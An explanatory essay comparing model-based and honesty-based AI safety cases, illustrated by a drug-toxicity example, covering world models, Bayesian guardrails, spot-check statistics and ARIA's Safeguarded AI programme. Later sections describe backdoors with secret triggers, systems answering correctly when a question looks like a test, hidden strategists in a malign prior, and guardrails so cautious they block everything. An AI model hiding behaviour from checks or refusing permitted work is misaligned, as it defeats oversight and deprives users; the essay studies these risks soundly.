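In the participants' bodies, the two enzymes together convert 15% of the drug, which makes 60 mg. The model doesn't include the second enzyme, and it allows for shares that never occur in anyone, but the guarantee still holds because the true share is within the range.

The same reasoning applies to probabilities, which is why the formal definition has the world model return a *set* of distributions. Provided the true distribution is in the set for every situation that the system can bring about,

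real chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm that the model allows.

The modellers must keep the full range of possible shares instead of averaging over it. Suppose they treated every share between 0% and 20% as equally likely and considered a dose of 600 mg, which overwhelms the liver if the share exceeds 16.7%. They would calculate a one-in-six chance of harm, but if the true share were 18% in everyone, the dose would harm every participant. With the range, the verifier has to consider the worst case of 20%, so it rejects the dose. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which people can express as probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for choosing probabilities.

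Over-approximation also means that the auditor only has to check whether the model rules out anything that could really happen, rather than whether each statement describes the liver correctly. The dangerous statements are those that set a limit or exclude a possibility. If the model allows too much, the company may reject a good drug, but participants are no worse off.

For the painkiller, she would first want evidence that the share never exceeds 20% in any potential participant, including people who have unusual genes or take other medicines. At 30%, even the cautious 400 mg dose would produce 120 mg of the reactive product. She would check the liver's assumed capacity in the same way, since a participant with liver disease might neutralise only 50 mg. She would also look for assumptions that two problems never occur together, such as a high share and a low capacity.

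Her hardest task would be to find missing variables. The range from 0% to 20% covers any number of unknown enzymes, but only if they all make the same reactive product. If one of them makes a different poison that the model does not track, widening the existing ranges would not help, so she has to judge whether the model includes every kind of damage that the specification concerns.

Modellers can't just make every range as wide as possible. If the share could be anything from 0% to 100%, no dose above 100 mg would pass, and 100 mg might be too little to relieve pain. To certify a useful dose, they need to know something about the liver, and the auditor has to check that knowledge.

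### Whether anyone can model biology and society well enough

Many people's first reaction to this programme is that the world is too complicated for it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this objection and reply that a world model should include uncertainty about itself. They give a simple formula. If the AI meets its specification within the model over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the AI meets the specification in reality with probability at least

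(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a 30-day trial with one step a day and ε at one in a thousand, this comes to about 97%, far short of the company's target of one failure in 10,000. Reaching the target would require an ε of about one in 300,000. The formula keeps the guarantee from being stronger than the model supports, but somebody still has to justify the value of ε. Nobody could defend a figure that small for a poorly understood organ, so no certificate should be issued.

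They also argue that the AI systems people fear most would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, an accurate world model must be possible. This is a reasonable point about deliberate takeovers, but it doesn't follow that people could read such a model, which might exist only in the AI's weights. The argument also doesn't address accidents, because a company can poison trial participants without being able to predict anything about them.

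Their broadest reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure a given outcome, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. This seems right for claims about outcomes, although LawZero avoids some of the difficulty by claiming less, since its safety case doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes about the liver.

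Worden argues that a world model confined to physics and nature would miss much of the harm an AI can do, because an AI's actions also affect what people believe and how they treat one another. He concludes that the model must also cover the social and mental worlds. Human behaviour is harder to model than the liver, and even the painkiller trial depends on it. A participant might take a double dose after a bad night, or not mention that she drinks.

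Dalrymple and colleagues share some of this doubt. They think it unlikely that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest over-approximating people instead. The model would list possible actions for each person, without probabilities, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe whichever of these actions people take.

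This works when the system can tolerate whatever people do. But if participants may take any number of tablets, the verifier can't certify any dose of the painkiller. The company could restrict what people can do, for example by having nurses hand out each dose in a clinic. The certificate would then cover the trial but not the years afterwards, when patients keep the tablets at home.

### What the specification leaves out

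Even a perfect world model would not help if the company asked the wrong question. For example, a certificate about liver failure can be valid for a drug that stops the heart. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" for showing that a system meets its specification and "validation" for ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A proof can verify the system, but validation still requires people to think about what could go wrong.

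Writing down everything that matters is difficult because words such as "harm" have disputed borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some normal standard and a different event would have led to a better outcome. They admit that applying this across a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge". The company might instead use something measurable, such as the level of liver enzymes in the blood. But an AI searching hard for compounds that keep enzyme levels low might find some that damage the liver without raising them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

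Dalrymple and colleagues offer several partial remedies. Designers can set a condition that is stricter than necessary, for example that the drug must form no reactive product at all. They can also specify the behaviour of a whole system when its parts are hard to describe. For example, engineers can state what counts as safe driving even though nobody can state precisely what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly. AI systems could help by criticising a draft specification or by finding cases where two drafts disagree.

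They add that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do or avoid. The honesty-based case has a similar problem, because its Guardrail checks only for harms that the designers have named. The designers can describe those harms in ordinary language, which is easier to write, but the Guardrail then relies on the Predictor to interpret them. Ordinary language interpreted by a black-box AI is at Level 2 on the paper's scale for specifications, which runs from 0 to 7.

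### Narrower promises

The strongest reply to both objections is to guarantee less. One of the paper's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the proof needs a model of the machine and hardly any biology. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI must reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxic chemical. That version requires a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease, so it faces the same difficulties as the toxicity theory.

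Monitoring can reduce the damage when a model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues propose watching a deployed system for observations that contradict its world model, and switching to a simpler backup if any appear. The company could measure the reactive product in participants' blood and stop the trial if more than 20% of the drug was turning into it. It could also make each certificate expire after two weeks and require a new one before the trial continues.

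Neither measure helps much if the damage comes before the warning or takes years to appear. Monitors also have to measure the right thing, and the company would not think to test for a poison its theory left out. These measures work best where the danger is already known but its size is uncertain.

### From gatekeepers to verified software

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple directed it first, and Ammann, Dalrymple's co-author on the paper, has since taken over. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" that let only verified outputs through. In April 2025, nine teams were starting work on quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical settings, according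 to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The plan changed that November, when ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities without special funding. ARIA redirected the money to open-source tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann also gives a political reason: governments now seem less likely to agree soon on requiring gatekeepers.

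Work on world models continues and is mostly mathematical. In August 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. Together they aim to produce formal languages in which people and AI systems can describe many parts of the world and "soundly over approximate" them. The programme runs until the end of 2027. The project closest to the drug company's problem concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and mathematically modelled how medicines reach patients, but not what the medicines do in the body.

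By October, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. It was also inviting more teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. These teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team will attack each finished system. The attacks test the assumptions behind a proof as well as the code, because an attacker can try things the proof's model left out.

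Ammann gives the most concrete results so far in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters, mid-2026). Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf AI models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

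These results weaken the old objection that proofs take too much work to produce. They provide much less evidence about whether anyone can audit a large world model, because software is an unusually easy case. A proof about zlib needs a model of how the programming language works, and the people who designed that language wrote down its rules, but no such specification exists for a natural system like the liver. ARIA has not announced a system that combines an AI, an audited model of some natural process and a proof of safety.

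Ammann includes scientific modelling among the programme's possible later uses, with climate and epidemics as examples. She writes that the goal there is models that are more formal and easier to audit, "not certified autonomy". Because the causes in these fields are uncertain, she expects that verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency checks would help find contradictions in a theory of ten million statements, but they would not have found the second enzyme, because a theory with only one enzyme is consistent.

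## Whether the honesty-based case can do without anyone reading the theories

The model-based case needs an auditor who thinks to ask about a second enzyme. The honesty-based case seems not to, because an honest system would give some weight to theories with a second enzyme even if nobody asked.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that a system of this kind can put an upper limit on the real probability of harm if it weighs theories correctly, even though nobody knows which theory is true.

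### The most pessimistic credible theory

The argument begins with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. A majority vote may overrule that member, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that anyone on it gives, its estimate can't be lower than that member's. Real theories are not equally credible, so the method first discards those that the data have made too unlikely.

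Suppose the drug company's system has four theories about a new compound. The system keeps a theory if its weight is at least 5% (the fraction α) of the combined weight of that theory and all the more credible ones.

| Theory | Weight | Running total | Chance of liver failure | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One enzyme acts on the drug | 70% | 70% | 0.1% | Yes |
| A second enzyme makes more of the same product | 20% | 90% | 4% | Yes |
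| A second enzyme makes a different poison | 8% | 98% | 30% | Yes |
| The drug provokes an immune attack on the liver | 2% | 100% | 90% | No |

The system then takes the highest chance of harm among the theories it kept, which is 30%, and refuses to release the compound if this exceeds the company's threshold. With a threshold of 10%, it refuses. The weighted average chance of harm across all four theories is about 5%, so a system that used the average would release the compound. If the third theory is true, patients would then face a 30% chance of harm.

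If the fourth theory is true, the limit of 30% is wrong. The guarantee therefore depends on the true theory being among those kept. Bengio and colleagues prove that it will be, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every proposed action, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

For 95% confidence, δ is 5%. If the prior gave the true theory a 10% chance, α would have to be below 0.5%. An α that low would bring back the fourth theory and raise the limit to 90%.

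The proof works because evidence produced by the true theory can count against it through bad luck, but seldom by much. The inverse of the true theory's weight behaves like a share price that never rises on average. Such a price has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value. So the true theory has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior weight, and a small enough α keeps it under consideration. The result holds even when each observation depends on earlier choices, as when a company decides which compound to test next after seeing the last result.

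### What the bound assumes

No person reads a theory at any step of this method. But the true theory must have some prior weight, and the paper gives an example of what can happen if it has none. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, one that it lands heads 60% of the time and one that it lands heads 40% of the time. As the tosses accumulate, the system keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

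Even a true theory that the prior includes may have a tiny weight. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and ten million statements would take far more than 1,000 bits. For 95% confidence, α would have to be twenty times smaller than the true theory's prior probability. The system would then keep almost any short theory that the data had not contradicted, such as the theory that every compound released after a certain future date will be deadly, so it would refuse everything. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, and note that no amount of data is guaranteed to fix it.

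The machine also has to calculate the weights and find the most pessimistic theory each time somebody proposes an action. The authors expect a full theory to be too large even for this calculation, so they suggest looking for limits that need only partial explanations, similar to the cautious stories people imagine about what could go wrong. If that worked, the machine itself would be relying on partial inspection.

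### Ten actions and 1,024 theories

They tested the method in a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. A program repeatedly chose among ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. An unknown subset of the features determined each action's average reward, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. A run lasted up to 25 steps, but a reward above a set level caused an explosion and ended it early, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. The researchers averaged the results over 10,000 runs.

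When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to one, it blocked hardly any, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The averaging guardrail prevented every explosion only when the permitted risk was small. Even a guardrail given the true theory let through many explosions when it permitted a 10% risk per action. A program that took that risk on all 25 steps would have a 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93% chance of an explosion.

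With 1,024 equally likely theories, the formula gives a useful guarantee only if α is below 1/1,024, and 95% confidence requires an α below about one in 20,000. At larger values, the limit was still at or above the true risk much more often than the formula guaranteed, but mostly for the milder actions. For actions with a 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. Unless α was small, the method was therefore least reliable for the actions where it mattered most. But a very small α left the program with few actions it could take.

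The experiment supports the idea that a machine can sometimes limit harm without a human reader. But it was an easy case, because the true theory was certain to be among the 1,024, the program could check them all, and the harm, an explosion, was unmistakable. The bound also doesn't carry over to the 2026 design, whose Guardrail uses the average probability of harm instead of the most pessimistic one. The safety theorem for that design measures harm by the honest posterior, not by the true theory, so an honest system with no goals could still do harm.

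### A hazard that the data do not show

Suppose the new compound causes liver failure in half of the people with a rare gene variant, and nobody in the company's data carries it. A theory in which carriers are at risk then fits the data no better than one in which they are not. If the prior favoured the harmless theory by fifty to one, the posterior does too, and an honest answer puts a carrier's risk at about 1%. More training will not correct this, because it only brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, and changing the posterior requires new data.

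In 2026 Bengio and colleagues placed this problem out of scope, calling it a "separate, credible question" whether the dataset contains enough information for the posterior to recognise the relevant hazards. They require the data to become fully informative about the causes of observable events as the dataset grows without limit, but the company has to decide with the data it has. The 2024 method would offer some protection, because with α below about 2% it would keep the theory in which carriers are at risk and act on the risk it predicts.

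Someone who read a sample of the theory would almost certainly miss the few statements about this variant. Reading all of it would help only someone who knew something the data did not contain, such as a geneticist who had seen a similar drug harm carriers. Without such knowledge, a reader could read all ten million statements and agree with them. The company would learn more from a small, careful study of carriers.

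### Acceptable answers that add up to harm

The Guardrail judges one answer at a time, but patients experience the effects of all of them. The 2026 argument covers this with its assumption about the whole deployment, known as guardrail adequacy:

a_H(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe.

The condition is that a system using the honest posterior Pₙ with its Guardrail would not raise the log-odds of harm H by more than the overall limit, A_safe. Bengio and colleagues stress that the rule for single answers does not imply this condition. Somebody has to check or assume it for each kind of harm and each way of using the system.

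Suppose drug A blocks the enzyme that clears drug B from the body. One team asks about A, and the system correctly rates it as low-risk because nobody is taking it with B. A year later, another team asks about B. The Guardrail's estimate can take earlier answers into account, but the design makes this optional. If the estimate leaves them out, the system may also pass B, and some patients will take both drugs even though the system answered both teams honestly.

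Much of the safety case depends on this condition. A perfectly trained Predictor is only as safe as the posterior, so if the posterior fails the condition, training moves the Predictor towards a dangerous target. Most Predictors very close to that target would presumably be dangerous too, so R_shell, the largest dangerous fraction in any loss band, would be near one and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

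A complete reading of the theory would reveal the interaction between A and B, but the reader would also need to know which answers the system would release, and to whom. Someone reading only part of the theory would have to pick this pair out of fifty trillion. It makes more sense to inspect the release rule, which is short and written by people. If the overall limit is 2 and the company expects 1,000 answers, the rule might allow each answer a rise of 0.002. Where the risk of harm is already 1%, this would block any answer that raised it above about 1.002%, so the system might seldom answer.

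Even this budget works only if the separate increases in risk add up as its designers assume. Risks can also compound, as when two drugs together do far more damage than the sum of their separate risks. Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment must establish how the increases combine. They also leave open what happens when several Predictors interact.

### A word read in an unintended sense

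An honest answer about harm is useful only if the system means by "harm" what its users mean. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues considered two theories that differ only in what "harm" means. In the first it means that harm has occurred, and in the second that somebody has recorded harm. No observation can distinguish the two theories as long as the records are accurate, but the first time a record is wrong, the evidence favours the second theory, which has the wrong meaning.

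For example, suppose the system gives a 50% chance that "liver damage" means actual damage, as intended, and a 50% chance that it means a positive test. A patient's liver is then damaged, but a faulty test reports that it is healthy. If such a report had a 1% chance under the intended meaning and a 99% chance under the other, the probability of the intended meaning falls to 1%. A second such case lowers it to about 0.01%. The system is now almost sure that "liver damage" means a positive test, so it will honestly rate a compound as safe when the test cannot detect the damage that the compound causes.

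With a small enough α, the 2024 method keeps both meanings until the records first fail. While it keeps both, the system can refuse any action that would corrupt the records, provided that tampering is a harm under the theory with the intended meaning. The 2024 paper claims no protection after the first failure.

The 2026 design improves on this by treating a laboratory's statement that a liver is healthy as a claim, and the state of the liver as a separate, unobserved fact. The system can then explain a wrong report as a mistake, but it still has to learn what the unobserved statement means. Bengio and colleagues ask for semantic coverage: the Predictor must never confidently rule out the intended meaning unless the data logically exclude it. Any remaining ambiguity should show up as uncertainty and make the Guardrail more cautious. They expect training to achieve this because a word's meaning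 has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions all at once, and a deviant meaning would take extra bits to describe. They present this expectation as an assumption for developers to test.

They also argue that isolated misreadings do little damage, and that misreadings that all contribute to the same harm should be rare. This is persuasive for random slips, but less so for the word that names the harm, because the Guardrail uses that word in every check, so one misreading can affect them all. If the word is misinterpreted in the posterior itself, the theorem will not account for the harm, because it relies on the posterior's probability of H.

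A random sample of the theory would probably not expose the problem, because nearly every sentence about liver damage looks right under both meanings. A complete reading would reach the few statements where the two meanings differ, such as those about what happens when a test kit is faulty. A partial reading could also work well if the reader thought to start with those statements, and it might take only a handful of them. In the 2026 design, which doesn't require a written theory, the inspector would have to ask the system about the same cases.

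### A strategist inside a theory

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that even a perfect predictor might favour a theory with a hidden strategist in it. His argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, which Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains in detail. This prior assigns weight to every computer program that could have produced the data, with exponentially more weight for shorter programs. The Scientist AI's prior also gives more weight to shorter descriptions.

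Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. Those beings might work out that somebody elsewhere uses this prior to make important decisions. They could then arrange for part of their universe to reproduce that person's data exactly, up to some crucial question, and then give whatever answer suited them. The program describing their universe would count as a good theory because it had predicted all the data so far. If it were 20 bits shorter than the true theory, it would get about a million times the weight. The predictor's answer would then serve the goals of those beings, even though the predictor has no goals of its own.

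The argument is disputed. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes his earlier view that the prior's reasoning was sound. On that view, if the prior gives real weight to the possibility that someone is simulating us and may interfere, then we should too, and this is not an attack. He now partly agrees with Christiano. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* questions whether anyone could understand the prior well enough to control its predictions without the enormous computing power needed to use it. One reply to that post was that most problems can be solved by both slow and fast methods, so the beings might find a shortcut.

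A more practical objection, from a commenter on Wyeth's post, is that nobody can run the universal prior and the argument may not apply to the approximations that real machines use. This is probably LawZero's best reason not to worry much about the argument today, since a neural network trained on drug data has no obvious way of finding such a program. But LawZero cannot rely entirely on this objection, because its case includes the claim that more training brings the Predictor closer to the exact posterior.

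Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. They add that if an explanation involving such an agent came to dominate, it would be "detectable by querying Q's explanations for the data", where Q is the Predictor. They also expect the posterior to become more cautious, because a theory that includes a malicious agent should predict the harm the agent will do.

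The point about caution holds for ordinary deceivers. If one manufacturer secretly wrote forty favourable studies of its own compound, a theory that includes this fact makes the compound look more dangerous. In Christiano's scenario, however, the strategist chooses the theory's predictions, including those about harm. The theory can therefore rate a poisonous compound as safe, and the Guardrail won't reject it. The safety theorem doesn't help either, because the posterior it uses as its standard is now wrong. The reply's remaining point is that somebody should examine the system's explanations, which is a form of partial inspection.

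Reading might not be enough. If the theory contains one statement that an agent is choosing the data, a random sample of 500 statements out of ten million has a 0.005% chance of including it. A reader who started with the theory's most general assumptions would have a better chance of finding it, and a complete reading should find it. But a program that describes a universe need not mention that universe's inhabitants. They would emerge from its laws over billions of years, so someone could read every line without learning that they exist.

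The 2024 method offers a partial defence because it acts on the highest estimate of harm. As long as the method keeps the true theory, a strategist's reassuring theory cannot lower that estimate. A strategist could still raise the estimate and so block a useful drug.

### Excluding hidden goals and using the system safely

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim that nobody needs to read the theories to establish that hidden goals are improbable under stated assumptions. They do not claim that the system can be used safely without anyone reading the theories. Their safety argument covers only misalignment that arises in the Predictor itself, not deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by missing data. LawZero likewise presented the paper as an answer to the danger that AI systems "quietly become goal-directed".

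Bengio has put the idea more broadly elsewhere, telling 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs an interview podcast, that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The published summary of his earlier talk also describes the guarantees as sufficient for safety. This is reasonable if "safety" means protection from an AI that schemes against its users. A drug company would use the word more widely. Even if it accepted the theorem and both factors were as small as the authors hope, it would still need evidence about carriers of the gene variant before it released the compound.

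The narrower claim also has a gap. The theorem covers dangerous departures from the posterior that arise in training, but a strategist in the posterior itself would influence the answers of even a perfectly trained Predictor. The argument for ruling that out depends partly on the assumption that the prior is neutral and partly on someone questioning the system about its explanations.

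## What spot-checks can establish

If every statement in a random sample of the toxicity theory is true, the drug company learns that errors are uncommon. The unchecked statements could still include an error, and sometimes a single one is enough to hurt people.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fraction p of the statements is false. The probability that n random checks find no error is then about

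(1 − p)ⁿ.

If more than about 3/n of the statements were false, the company would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean sample of n statements. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the error rate. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

Medical researchers call this shortcut the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975 in the medical literature and notes that regulators require it when a particular side effect never appeared in a drug's trials. If none of 3,000 participants has a seizure, the drug could still cause seizures in one patient in 1,000.

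For the toxicity theory, a clean sample of 500 statements gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the error rate, which allows up to 60,000 false statements. A clean sample of 3,000 lowers the limit to 0.1%, or 10,000 false statements. The limit on the rate is the same for a larger theory, but it allows more errors. In a theory of ten billion statements, 3,000 clean checks would still allow ten million false ones.

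The true number of errors may be far below the limit. The company's confidence that the number is below the limit should also depend on what it had reason to believe before it drew the sample.

### Ten thousand errors or one

In the chatbot example from the honesty-based case, the Guardrail has to underestimate the risk 10,000 times before the harm occurs. Suppose it makes ten million harm estimates in all, so that one in 1,000 is wrong. The probability that 3,000 random checks miss every wrong estimate is

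0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the checks find at least one with a probability of about 95%.

In the model-based case, a single false statement can void a certificate, as the missing enzyme did. If one statement in ten million is false, the same 3,000 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it (3,000 / 10,000,000).

| Errors among ten million | Chance that 3,000 random checks find at least one | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
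|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 9,500,000 |
| 100 | 3% | about 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 26% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | about 300 |

To have a 95% chance of finding a lone error, the company would have to check 95% of the theory. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about crime surveys. If 99% of a city's residents answer and none report a burglary, there were probably none, but if only 10% answer, there could easily have been some.

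The 95% figure doesn't depend on what causes the errors. One misunderstanding could produce all 10,000 of them. That would undermine the argument that such a pattern is rare, but a random sample would be just as likely to include one of the errors. An engineer who traced that error to its source might then find the rest.

The figure depends on how many correct estimates are mixed in with the wrong ones. If the 10,000 errors were spread among a billion estimates, 3,000 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding one. Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous Predictors to become rarer as the number of possible questions grows, but that growth also makes a random sample of the questions less likely to catch one.

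The remedy is to sample the estimates that the Guardrail makes in use. An operator could check one in every 1,000 of the chatbot's replies on the day the Guardrail accepts it. There would then be a 5% chance that 3,000 wrong decisions go by before a check finds one. A check would therefore probably find an error early enough to stop a harm that requires 10,000 wrong decisions.

### Why the comparison favours the honesty-based case

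These figures make the honesty-based case look much easier to check, but that case also establishes less, because its theorem doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. If the system has wrongly cleared a single toxic compound, the company's 3,000 checks again have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

The theorem covers harms that require only a few errors, if those errors are very large. The idealised calculation in Bengio and colleagues' appendix uses the squared size of the errors, so one error ten times as large as another counts a hundred times as much. But the chance of finding errors by random sampling depends only on their number. If ten enormous underestimates among ten million were enough to cause the harm, 3,000 random checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding one.

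Real systems also make ordinary mistakes. Suppose 1% of the harm estimates are wrong for innocent reasons, some too high and some too low. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 of these errors. If the system also had the dangerous pattern, the sample would contain about 33. That difference is too small to detect, because chance alone moves the count by five or six. To detect the extra errors reliably by counting, the company would need roughly 110,000 checks, even if it knew the ordinary error rate exactly.

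Investigators could learn more by studying each error they found. Thirty unrelated slips would be reassuring, but three underestimates that all concerned lonely users late at night would call for a closer look. However, the conclusion would then depend on the investigators' judgement and would no longer come with a simple probability.

### Checks without an answer key

A spot-check also needs a right answer to compare with. Toxicologists can test whether an enzyme breaks down a compound. It is harder to test an estimate that a chatbot's reply has a 2% chance of contributing to a user's breakdown. If the user stays well, that is consistent with an estimate of 0.01%, 2% or 20%. A single outcome therefore gives very little evidence about a single estimate, though auditors can test large groups of such estimates for calibration.

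The theorem's standard is even harder to apply because it defines errors as departures from the honest posterior, which is what the data gave reason to expect. Nobody can calculate that posterior for a system of this size. If the data were misleading on some question, a Predictor could match the posterior exactly, and an auditor who compared its prediction with the outcome would still record an error.

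Checkers also miss errors. If the toxicologists recognise a wrong estimate only 70% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 10,000 falls from 95% to 88%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly says that before relying on a drug trial's finding of no side effects, a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

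### Errors where nobody samples

The rule of three assumes that the sample is drawn at random from the whole collection being judged. The company's easiest checks don't meet this condition. The company can test the system on 500 older compounds because their trial results are on record, but it wants to use the system on new compounds, and the system may make its errors on an unfamiliar class of molecules.

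Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. By the calculation above, that conclusion has about 63% confidence, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is three failures in a million miles. They add that conditions might well change, because human drivers could become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. On their scale for verifiers, which runs from 0 to 10, randomised tests are at Level 3 and strong guarantees begin at Level 8.

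Someone could also place the errors deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues mention research showing that an attacker can make a model misbehave only when the input contains a secret trigger, and that detecting such a backdoor can be as hard as breaking a code. Random questions would almost never contain the trigger. A system with goals of its own might also answer correctly whenever a question looked like a test.

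A written theory partly avoids this problem because its statements are fixed before anyone draws the sample. In the 2025 design, the company could number the statements in its file and sample them at random. The 2026 design has no file, so someone has to decide which questions to draw from, and the result applies only to questions drawn in the same way. The closest equivalent is to sample the log of real answers, since the system gave those answers before the auditor picked them, but the log contains nothing about next year's compounds.

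The company can reduce the risk of leaving part of the theory unchecked by dividing the theory into groups and sampling each one, but the results for each group will be less precise. If it spreads 3,000 checks evenly over 100 classes of compounds, each class gets 30, and a class with no errors in its sample could still have an error rate of nearly 10%. The company might therefore take most of its sample from the classes it plans to test in people.

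### Auditing only what a proof uses

The model-based case allows better than random checks, because a certificate usually depends on a small part of the theory and a computer can work out which part.

One established technique is cone-of-influence reduction. The computer starts with the quantities in the safety specification, adds everything that affects them, then everything that affects those, until it finds nothing new. It can then drop the rest of the model. For the painkiller, it would keep the enzymes and the liver's capacity and drop the part of the theory about hearing loss.

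Tracing dependencies often keeps more of the model than the proof needs. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, describe a way to find an inductive validity core, a smaller part of the model that is sufficient by itself to prove the property. Their example is a program that combines each new input with its previous output using some function f, takes the absolute value of the result and adds it to a running total. The property is that the total never becomes negative. The total depends on f, so tracing dependencies keeps f. But an absolute value is never negative, whatever f does, so the proof doesn't need f and the core leaves it out.

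The obvious way to find a core is to remove one statement at a time, retry the proof, and put the statement back if the proof fails. With ten million statements this would take ten million attempts, and some might never finish. Ghassabani and colleagues start from a finished proof instead. The software that checks each step can report which statements it used, and they discard the rest. In their experiments, the cores were much smaller than the sets of statements left by dependency tracing.

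If every statement in the core is true of real livers, so is the conclusion, even if every other statement in the theory is false. Suppose the core for the painkiller's certificate has 400 statements. Ten experts, each checking one statement a day, could finish in eight weeks. If the certificate depended on the lone false statement that 3,000 random checks had a 0.03% chance of finding, that statement would be among the 400. Whether the company caught it would then depend on how good the experts were.

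The core may not always be this small. A specification about one reactive product might need a few hundred statements, but one that covers any serious harm to a participant would draw on every mechanism in the theory by which a drug can hurt someone.

A conclusion can also have several cores. A theory might imply that a compound is safe for the liver because the kidneys remove it within minutes, and separately because it cannot enter liver cells. Either reason is enough, and the software may report only one. If the experts find an error in that one, they should ask for another before discarding the certificate.

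A core can also expose a worthless certificate. Ghassabani and colleagues warn that a proof can succeed because of a mistake in the model or in the property, and that modellers can restrict the modelled environment so much that the system fails in the real one. An extreme case is a contradiction, from which anything follows. If two of the ten million statements conflicted, a verifier could certify the painkiller at any dose. The core might then consist of only those two statements, and an expert would notice that neither mentioned the dose.

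Omitted mechanisms are harder to notice. The second enzyme isn't in the core because it isn't in the theory. The core does contain the equation that sets the reactive product at 5% of the dose, which implies that nothing else makes it. An expert who spends a day on that line is much more likely to question this implication than someone who reads it among ten million others. But if nobody has discovered the second enzyme yet, eight weeks of careful reading won't reveal it.

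### Proofs that a few random bits can test

Checking the derivation is a separate task from checking the statements it starts from. A machine's proof that a dose is safe might have billions of steps, and one invalid step can ruin it. A random sample of the steps would almost certainly miss the invalid one, just as a random sample of the starting statements would miss a single false one.

Mathematics offers a way round this. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which shows that anyone with a proof can rewrite it in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof. If the claim is false, the checker rejects any supposed proof with a probability of at least one half, so twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of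 being fooled to less than one in a million.

The rewriting works by spreading every error over the whole text. As a simpler example, suppose two lists of 1,000 numbers differ in one place. Someone who compares one randomly chosen place has a 0.1% chance of noticing. Suppose we instead use each list as the coefficients of a polynomial and write out the polynomial's values at a million different points. Two different polynomials of this size can agree at no more than 999 points, so comparing the values at one random point reveals the difference with a probability of at least 99.9%. The actual theorem is more complicated because the checker must also test that the text has the required form.

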